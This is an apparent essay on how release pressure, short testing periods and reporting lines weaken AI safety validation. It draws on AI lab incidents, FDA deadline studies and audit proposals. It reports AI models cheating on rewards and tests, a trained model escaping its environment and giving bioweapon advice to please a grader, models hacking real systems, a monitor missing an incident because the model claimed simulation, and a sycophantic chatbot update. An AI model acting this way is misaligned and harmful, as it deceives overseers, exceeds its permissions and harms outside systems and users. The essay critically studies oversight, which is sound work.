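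In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. In the terms of the example, it cut new submissions to zero so that the reviewers could catch up. It rebuilt the software and the review process, asked the engineers who owned the environments to test and fix them, and required every fixed environment to pass a new certification before training could use it again. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use, for problems that included broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. (In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.)

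Some reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not blame haste for these mistakes, though overload would make them more likely. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 100 are faulty, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 90 sound ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the 90 correct warnings, 18 faulty environments go back into use, in addition to the 10 that the monitor missed.

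Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on, or could have cheated on, to find out what faulty environments can do. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The model had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Because the experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments, it does not show what would happen if only one in ten were faulty. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its models' break-ins that year, but presents this as a hypothesis.

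Anthropic traced the accidental training on chains of thought to incorrect software settings, and also found problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. More reviewers would have found more faults, but the messy code would have kept causing them.

### A model that repaired its own tests

When engineers are short of time, they can ask a model to do some of the work. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, to analyse results and to fix problems "under time pressure". The company warned that a model with bad goals could influence the system meant to measure it. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

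Anthropic judged that the risk was small because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The first reason depends on confidence in the training methods, which is part of what the tests are supposed to check. The second is circular to the extent that the evidence came from tests the model had helped to repair. Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute helps because it found no attempts by Opus 4.6 to sabotage safety research, although the institute had only three working days and tested a limited set of situations.

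An ordinary mistake may be a bigger danger than a hostile model. Suppose a test program crashes on some long answers, and the model fixes the crash by skipping those answers. The program now runs smoothly but leaves out the hardest tasks, and a tired engineer with a deadline may not notice. Anthropic looked for similar faults by using a Claude model to compare results across its autonomy tests, and found errors in grading and in the handling of submissions. It concluded that these errors did not change the overall picture, because it had run each test 30 times, usually reported the best score, and did not rely on the automated tests to rule out the next threshold. That defence is fair, but it depends on having enough computing power for 30 runs.

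### How long testers get

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and other groups only days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4, released in 2023, had been tested for six months. Testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into that testing, according to Windows Central.

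OpenAI had promised to run specialised misuse tests that involve fine-tuning a model, or giving it extra training on a narrow subject such as biology, to see how dangerous it could become. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee called it bad practice to test snapshots instead of the released model.

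OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

Both sides have a point. Most of the critics were anonymous, although City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names one, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who complained that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do. Some testers also had more than a few days. METR described its work on o3 and o4-mini as taking three weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with the help of an AI model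 and spot-checked. Automation can do in a night what once took a team a month, but it works best for known dangers. Testers cannot write an automatic test in advance for a capability nobody has thought of, and they may need two months to discover it.

In 2026 the known testing periods were still short. In February, the UK institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6, and its American counterpart had a week. In April, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days, according to miclchen. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the UK institute had received no access to that model before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business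 days is appropriate for most serious risks. These periods are for outside evaluators, and a company's own staff can start much earlier.

Computing power can make up for some of the lost time, at least in the areas a company chooses to test. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on an automated search for ways around the model's safeguards, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for 29 days. OpenAI said it tested these safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release.

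Some faults take time to appear, however many chips are available. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period before a company uses a new model internally, noting that problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents are harder to find in short tests. For example, if an agent starts to go wrong only after accumulating memories for two weeks, testing a thousand copies for one week will not reveal the fault.

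### What more resources would not have found

Some measurements fail for reasons that more time would not fix. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts.

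More runs would narrow the range around each figure, but METR would still have to decide how to count cheating. More staff could help by writing tasks that are harder to cheat on, but a capable model may find new loopholes. METR treated none of the figures as reliable and based its judgement partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

The missed warning at Anthropic in 2026 is harder to assess. In September the company published a longer investigation of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models in the prompts that they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used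 a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Even ten thousand more runs of the existing tests would probably not have helped that audit. When Anthropic later built a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so three runs would reveal the failure more than 99% of the time. The audit missed it because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. More staff and time might have produced more varied tests, but someone would still have had to think of this situation.

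Anthropic could also have found the problem in the tests it regularly ran before release, because the break-ins happened during those tests. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random 5% sample of transcripts, for example, would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of those runs. Reviewing every transcript would have covered all seven but used more computing power.

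Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise the incident. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing chains of thought after the fact would have treated this as true and missed the incident, though they would have caught the other incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

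Anthropic's search for incidents shows how extra time and computing power could help. The company wanted to disclose the incidents soon, so it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts with a quick method and found three. It later admitted that this haste had also led it to claim too much about what the models believed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious, but by then Anthropic had come across a fourth while gathering transcripts for METR. In that incident, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and did not discover the break-in until August. A full review of the January transcripts might have found it before the release.

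## How pressure to release changes findings and decisions

Resource shortages keep validators from finding faults. Management pressure can also affect how the faults they do find are handled, because a manager who wants a model released quickly can dispute a result, withhold it, or persuade a validator to describe it differently. The manager may also openly decide to release the model despite the fault, which is a normal part of the job.

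### Accepting a risk and altering a finding

Suppose a validator reports that a model reveals private data in 2% of long conversations. The model would ship on the same day whether her manager signed a statement that the company accepts this risk because a filter should catch most of the leaks, or persuaded her to change "2%" to "rarely".

If a manager signs the release decision and leaves the figure in the file, anyone who reads the file can see the figure, judge the manager's reasons and, if the filter fails, work out who decided what. If the manager has the figure removed, the engineers who build the filter don't know how much it has to catch, the manager's superiors think the model is safer than it is, and next year's validators have nothing to compare their results with. Managers need validation because it can reveal things they would rather not believe. It can't do that if someone adjusts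 the findings to suit a decision, even if the decision was right.

A manager can still openly accept a severe risk whose consequences may fall on other people. Some safety frameworks therefore forbid certain releases. But if a manager may not release a model rated "high" risk, the only way to ship it is for the validators to rate it "medium", so all the pressure to release becomes pressure to lower the rating.

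A manager's request for a re-run can be hard to classify, because he may have noticed that the testers used the wrong snapshot or may simply dislike the score. It helps to ask whether he would have made the same request after a good score, since repeating only the tests with unwelcome scores biases the result. Readers can judge the repeat for themselves if the report gives both results and the reason for the re-run, but if the new score replaces the old one without disclosure, the manager has altered the finding.

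Softer wording can make a finding more accurate. If a model gave two of ten testers a step they could not find alone, a validator who writes that it "enables bioterrorism" has overstated her result, and her manager is right to ask for the numbers instead. But if he asks for "some uplift in limited settings", readers can't tell how many testers the model helped. A company could check an edit by showing the two versions to colleagues who have not seen the data and asking them to guess that number. If the edited version makes their guesses less accurate, the edit changed the finding.

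A manager may also cancel a test to save money. This influences what the validators test, even though it doesn't alter an existing finding. Readers may assume the test found no problems unless the report states that the validators did not run it.

### How pressure reaches a result

Validators can be under pressure even when no one makes an improper request. Once a company has set a launch date, raising a problem means asking colleagues to cancel their plans rather than helping them choose a date, so validators will probably want stronger evidence before they do it.

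When a score is borderline, pressure to release can influence how a validator reports it. If a company's capability threshold is 50 tasks out of 100 and a model completes 48, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 58%. A validator could write that the model scored below the threshold or that she could not rule out that it had reached it. Both statements are true, but only the second would delay the launch. Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about Opus 4.6 and its research threshold. Nothing suggests that managers pressured the 16 employees it surveyed, but opinions are easier to influence than scores.

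Testers' doubts may also never reach the executive who approves a release. If doubts have to pass through three layers of management and each layer passes on 80% of them, only about half reach the executive (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Managers may leave out the rest without meaning to hide anything, for example when they cut a ten-page report to one page. But if the executive then approves the release, she hasn't accepted the risks she wasn't told about.

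Even when a doubt about a model reaches senior management, commercial measures may outweigh it. Companies can count how many users like a new model and how often they return, while a tester who thinks the model behaves oddly may have only a few strange conversations as evidence. A product manager with rising numbers can easily win that argument.

### What a delay costs the validator

A small model shows how pressure can change a decision without changing the evidence. Suppose a validator believes that a model will cause serious harm with probability *p*. If she blocks a harmless model, she pays a personal cost *D* for causing the delay, such as angry colleagues or a lost promotion. If she approves a harmful one, she pays a personal cost *M* for missing the danger. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D* if she blocks the release and *p* × *M* if she approves it. Blocking costs her less when

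*p* > *D*/(*D* + *M*).

With *D* at 1 and *M* at 9, she blocks the release if she thinks harm is more than 10% likely. If managers make delay more painful and *D* rises to 9, she blocks it only if she thinks harm is more than 50% likely. If she puts the probability at 30%, she would therefore block the model in the first situation and approve it in the second, even though the evidence is the same and nobody has lied.

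Her position may be worse in practice, because a model that is never released does no harm, so she rarely gets evidence that she was right to block it. If her colleagues resent the delay whether or not the model was dangerous, she incurs *D* every time she blocks, and the bar becomes *D*/*M*. With *M* at 9, that is about 11% when *D* is 1 and 100% when *D* is 9. *M* can also shrink. If six people sign the approval, or the harm appears after she has changed jobs, she may face very little penalty for missing it.

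Making *M* very large would create the opposite problem. With *D* at 1 and *M* at 99, she would block any model with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, including many that the company ought to release. Her threshold should reflect how bad delay and harm would be for everyone affected, which matches how bad they would be for her only by luck.

The model is crude, because many validators care more about the truth than about their careers, and most can only advise against a release. But the imbalance it describes is familiar in government. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) argue in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that an agency is certain to be punished quickly for missing a deadline, whereas the damage to its reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and slow to appear. They studied medicines, which provide the best-known evidence on the subject.

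### Drug reviews that end just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Under a law passed that year, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The limit for standard drugs was at first 12 months and later ten. For priority drugs it was six. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

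In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine, they collected approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and looked for changes after the deadlines began. They also compared the later safety records of drugs approved close to a deadline with those of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if the FDA later added a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, to the label, or if the drug left the market for safety reasons. They found such problems in 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

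The FDA pointed out errors, and Carpenter conceded that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, though he said the agency's records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or roughly 13 and 11 drugs. At a 5% rate, the near-deadline group would have had four or five problem drugs, so the result depends on about nine drugs, few enough for a dispute over a few records to matter.

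In the 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and three co-authors confirmed that approvals pile up before the deadline. In the sixth month, when the deadline fell, the FDA approved priority drugs still under review at about eight times the rate of the fourth month. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped to about a twelfth of that peak. The researchers then examined 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were about three times as high, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were about seven times as high.

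A drug may reach the deadline because its risks make it slower to review, in which case the deadline did not cause its problems. The 2012 paper partly answers this by comparing such drugs with those approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the results were similar to its main findings. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct errors in the data and add factors that the 2012 paper left out. Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, whose performance was in question, but the criticism may still be right.

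Reviewers may also rush to meet deadlines that nobody imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The December drugs did not seem more novel or harder to review, and the harm was greater in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. The paper suggests that hurried reviewers lean towards approval because everyone can count approvals immediately, whereas side effects may take years to emerge.

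These studies make it plausible that a rush before a deadline lowers the quality of approvals, though the size of the effect is in doubt. They don't establish whether the deadlines were a bad idea, because faster approval also helps patients and, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, a regulator that is normally too cautious might do more good when it hurries.

The reasoning applies to AI better than the numbers do. AI validators also face obvious consequences for being late and uncertain ones for being wrong. But FDA reviewers work for a regulator and do not profit from the drugs they approve, while most AI validators work for the company that sells the model. A standard drug review takes months, so losing a few weeks may matter less than it would in a nine-day test period. AI companies can also withdraw a faulty chatbot much faster than doctors can find out that a drug damages the heart,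 which makes some mistakes less harmful, though withdrawal doesn't help if the model has already broken into someone's computers.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then a few months old. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff. The article relied on three anonymous sources, but a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed".

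*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reported that testing lasted nine days, with some people working more than 20 hours a day. Its sources said OpenAI had chosen 13 May for the launch because Google would open its annual developer conference the next day. The safety teams begged Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but told them this date could not move.

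OpenAI said it had not cut corners. According to the preparedness team's representative, a week was long enough to complete the tests, and the team had rehearsed them beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

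The fallback was a good idea because it lowers *D*. If a validator objects, the company swaps one version for another instead of cancelling the launch. But the fallback helps only with problems that testers find before the launch, and hurried testers find fewer. The representative said that the team's verdict afterwards was "Let's not do it again". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but by the spring of 2025 its test periods were again down to days, according to the Financial Times.

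A source told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI's team had not finished or verified all its tests by the launch of GPT-4o. The source said a researcher later found that the model appeared to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion (the ability to change people's minds or get them to do things). OpenAI had rated this risk "medium", and it had a rule against releasing any model it rated "high". The company replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

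OpenAI may be right that the test was flawed, since tests often are. But the company had a much stronger reason to look for flaws in the test that gave a "high" result than in the hurried one that gave a "medium". The fair course is to examine both equally closely and publish both results. The number of users proves little, because few people would notice a chatbot gradually changing their opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk in its framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. A researcher from outside OpenAI told the magazine that the company could reasonably handle such misuse through its terms of service, and that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

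Kahn and colleagues report a similar dispute over o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Many teams thought it was not ready, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to show investors that OpenAI was ahead, and managers overruled the objections. Two members of the board's safety committee said the release had involved rigorous evaluations. Neither article describes a manager telling a tester what to find. Even the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the rushed tests may well have reached the right answer.

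### The sycophantic update of April 2025

A sycophantic chatbot tries to please its users, for example by flattering them or agreeing with whatever they believe. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT worryingly sycophantic. It reinforced users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

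OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. The automated evaluations had looked good, and in a small A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to two versions, people seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

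By this account, the testers voiced their doubts and nobody altered a finding. The people in charge knew of the doubts and decided to go ahead. They made the decision openly, at least inside the company, but it was still bad for users.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same ratings to judge a model. A model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on a test that measures it. The testers' unease did not come from those ratings, so it deserved more weight than such a vague remark would normally get.

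Still, the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had felt that way about half of the updates, waiting each time would have delayed releases often.

Afterwards, OpenAI made hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned an early trial for volunteers. A tester with doubts can now point to a written commitment, which should make it easier to speak up. Somebody still has to decide how much unease is enough to act on, because OpenAI did not specify a threshold.

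OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* places the update after a series of hurried steps, including the launch of a research tool before its safety report, but that is only circumstantial evidence that haste played a part.

### Astra, August 2026

OpenAI handled its Astra model very differently, interpreting an uncertain result cautiously and disclosing it quickly. It concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to pause training if its models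 outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while others continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, kept its largest run on hold until 28 August, and delayed Astra's release.

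The Astra tests caused only some of this. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and gave the company time to secure its training systems. Earlier in the week of the announcement, a member of its technical staff had told a security conference that OpenAI was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The Astra finding led OpenAI to stop any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, whereas for other models of similar or slightly lower ability it required this only in reinforcement learning and evaluations. These restrictions were real, but less severe than stopping training because of a test result.

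The break-in and the publicity around it probably made caution easier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand information about their security on the same Thursday that OpenAI reached its conclusion. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta had just disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay in advance, while the White House was working on a process for evaluating models before release.

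In the decision model, an incident like this raises *M*, because everyone can now picture what a missed danger looks like. It also lowers *D*, because a company that has already paused its training will resent a further delay less. To use invented numbers, if *M* rose from 9 to 27 and *D* fell from 9 to 3, the bar for a delay would drop from 50% to 10%, so the same test result could have led to a launch in May and a delay in August. A similar result in a quiet month, with a rival about to launch, would test OpenAI's rule more strictly.

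OpenAI also had some commercial reasons to accept the Critical label. Defenders can see from the label how good the model is at finding security flaws, and OpenAI planned to offer them its advanced hacking features through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Outsiders also can't work out how much time the company gave up because, as Axios noted, it was unclear when Astra would have come out.

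## Separate oversight inside the company

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because its leaders chose to, and that month the choice was unusually easy. To give validators influence when slowing down is a harder choice, a company can have them report to someone other than the managers who want the model released.

A separate reporting line should make it less risky for validators to object. A validator who delays a product launch risks a good deal if the head of product sets her pay, but less if a board committee does. Her doubts should also pass through fewer managers before reaching senior leadership, leaving fewer chances for them to be filtered out.

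### Four powers, from advice to veto

A validator has the least power to act on a bad result when she can only advise. A manager can ignore her advice without giving a reason, and often nobody outside the meeting will know.

It helps if the validator can demand a written reply from the manager. The manager can still release the model, but he has to explain his decision in a document that others may read later, so he accepts the risk openly. The reply takes him only an hour or two to write, so validators can demand one often.

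The power to delay gives a validator time, often what she most lacks. With a five-day hold, she could repeat a borderline test before anyone makes a decision. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a much faster kind of hold for its research systems. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they should pause it if they are still unsure. A release with a fixed launch date can easily go ahead despite similar doubts, because it proceeds unless somebody makes a case against it.

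A validator with a veto can stop a release. This is the strongest power but also the hardest to use, because she takes all the blame for a late launch. She may save her veto for a disaster and let lesser problems through. She would probably influence more decisions if she had a veto only at a few severe thresholds and could delay a release or demand an answer in other cases.

### Builders, checkers and auditors

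Many banks and other large companies organise oversight using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three-lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists who advise the first line and check its work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board.

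For example, an engineer writes a training environment and tests it. A reviewer from another team checks whether a model could earn its reward by cheating. Later, an auditor picks 50 approved environments and finds out who dismissed each warning about them and why. The auditor doesn't need to judge whether the model is dangerous. An audit like this might have exposed mistakes sooner at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms in 2026.

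In this model the checkers are still part of management, so a chief executive can reorganise them or cut their staff. Only the auditors answer to the board. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue.

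### Who decided on Claude Opus 4.6

At Anthropic, the teams that tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities reported their findings. The Alignment Stress Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety arguments, then critiqued those findings. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the safety framework, had the final say.

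The stress testers could only advise. But a written critique stays on record even if someone ignores it. Anthropic sometimes publishes these critiques, as it did in 2025 with the team's review of a pilot report on sabotage risk.

If two people must both approve a release, either can veto it. But the Responsible Scaling Officer can be one of the people building the models. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan understands the models far better than most outsiders could, but a decision to stop would interrupt research he helps lead.

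Opus 4.6 went through this process in early February 2026. Later that month Anthropic rewrote its framework and withdrew its pledge to pause training, so its decisions about later models fall under different rules.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had a Preparedness team that evaluated risks, ran safety drills and reported regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), this group draws its members from across the company, assesses risk levels and safeguards, and makes recommendations to leadership. Under the framework's 2025 version, leaders may approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

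The advisory group has the weakest of the four powers, while the board committee has more power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 but left that September. The committee can delay a release, and since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, it can also halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. But directors work part-time and depend largely on what the leadership shows them. Their position would be stronger if they automatically received every recommendation that the leadership rejected.

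This process remained in place after the upheavals of 2026, at least formally. In May OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. In August it announced it needed a broader approach, but on 1 September it was still using the framework's thresholds to rate Astra.

Someone also has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and people can disagree. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said of that July's break-in at Hugging Face that an internally deployed OpenAI model appeared to have met the Critical criteria. OpenAI evidently disagreed, because five weeks later it called Astra its first Critical model. Calvin was relying on the published framework, while OpenAI had the test results but also an interest in the answer.

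### A proposal for internal audit

AI companies employ people who build models and people who check them, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone audits whether a whole company follows its safety framework. Their paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describes what such an audit might cover, who would do it, how often, and what the auditors would need to see.

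Auditors could examine model testing. This gives the most direct information about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases, and produces findings that soon go out of date. They could also examine the systems around a model, such as access controls and incident response, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can fail to detect that a control exists only on paper. The credit agency Equifax had documented its security policies, yet in 2017 attackers got in through a known flaw that it had failed to fix.

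A cheap audit of a company's decision-making could settle some disputes about validation. A source claimed that OpenAI had not finished or verified all its tests when it launched GPT-4o. An auditor could have checked that by comparing the dates on the test results with the date of the launch approval.

Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so a company auditing annually would release about three models between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but take a lot of staff time, so the paper recommends them only for the riskiest areas or after serious incidents. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, several times as long as the nine days of testing that GPT-4o reportedly received. Automated auditing can run continuously, but someone has to check the auditing software.

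Professional standards call for auditors to see everything they need. At an AI company, that could include model weights whose theft might be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest secure rooms, different levels of access, and time limits. They note that Apollo Research studied the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini under such restrictions. An auditor who sees only policies can confirm that a rule exists but not that anyone follows it, and should say so in the report.

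The paper favours a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This person would report directly to the board and be separate from both the safety and product teams, since the auditors have to examine both. Recruits from either side would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped design. A company could start faster by hiring an outside firm. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

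The paper supports this design with examples from other industries rather than a trial at an AI company, and its ratings of cost and independence are judgements. It also acknowledges an earlier warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. A board that rarely challenges a founder won't do so just because it receives an auditor's report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does at least require companies to assign someone to assess how they manage the gravest risks and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it doesn't specify who that should be.

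### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president role in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, according to Constantin's summary in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for the team's work, with separate owners for biological risk and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

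An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added OpenAI's response to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

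Both sides agree that different people are responsible for different risks, but disagree about whether those people still amount to a Preparedness team. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the name matters less than who combines the findings and who controls the validators' pay and budget.

A model that is fairly good at both hacking and working unsupervised could be dangerous, even if the hacking specialists and the autonomy specialists each report that it falls short of their threshold. A single team covering both abilities is more likely to notice the combined danger. Jain could also notice it if she has the time and staff to study the results together. But if she reports to a vice-president who also runs research, her objections have to pass through someone responsible for keeping research on schedule.

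Validators also have good reasons to work closely with developers. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. A validator who sits beside developers may hear about a new training method before anyone uses it. She can design tests early and often get faults fixed informally. But she may find it harder to disappoint people she works with every day, particularly if their manager decides whether to promote her. A company could keep most of the benefit by letting validators work among developers while someone other than the developers' manager controls the validators' pay, promotion and budget.

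On 7 August, about a week after the reported change, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. This suggests the company could still reach an unwelcome finding, whatever happened to the team. But this was one case under intense public scrutiny, and harm from weaker oversight would more likely appear when the public was paying less attention.

### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

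NASA reorganised its safety oversight after each of two disasters. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

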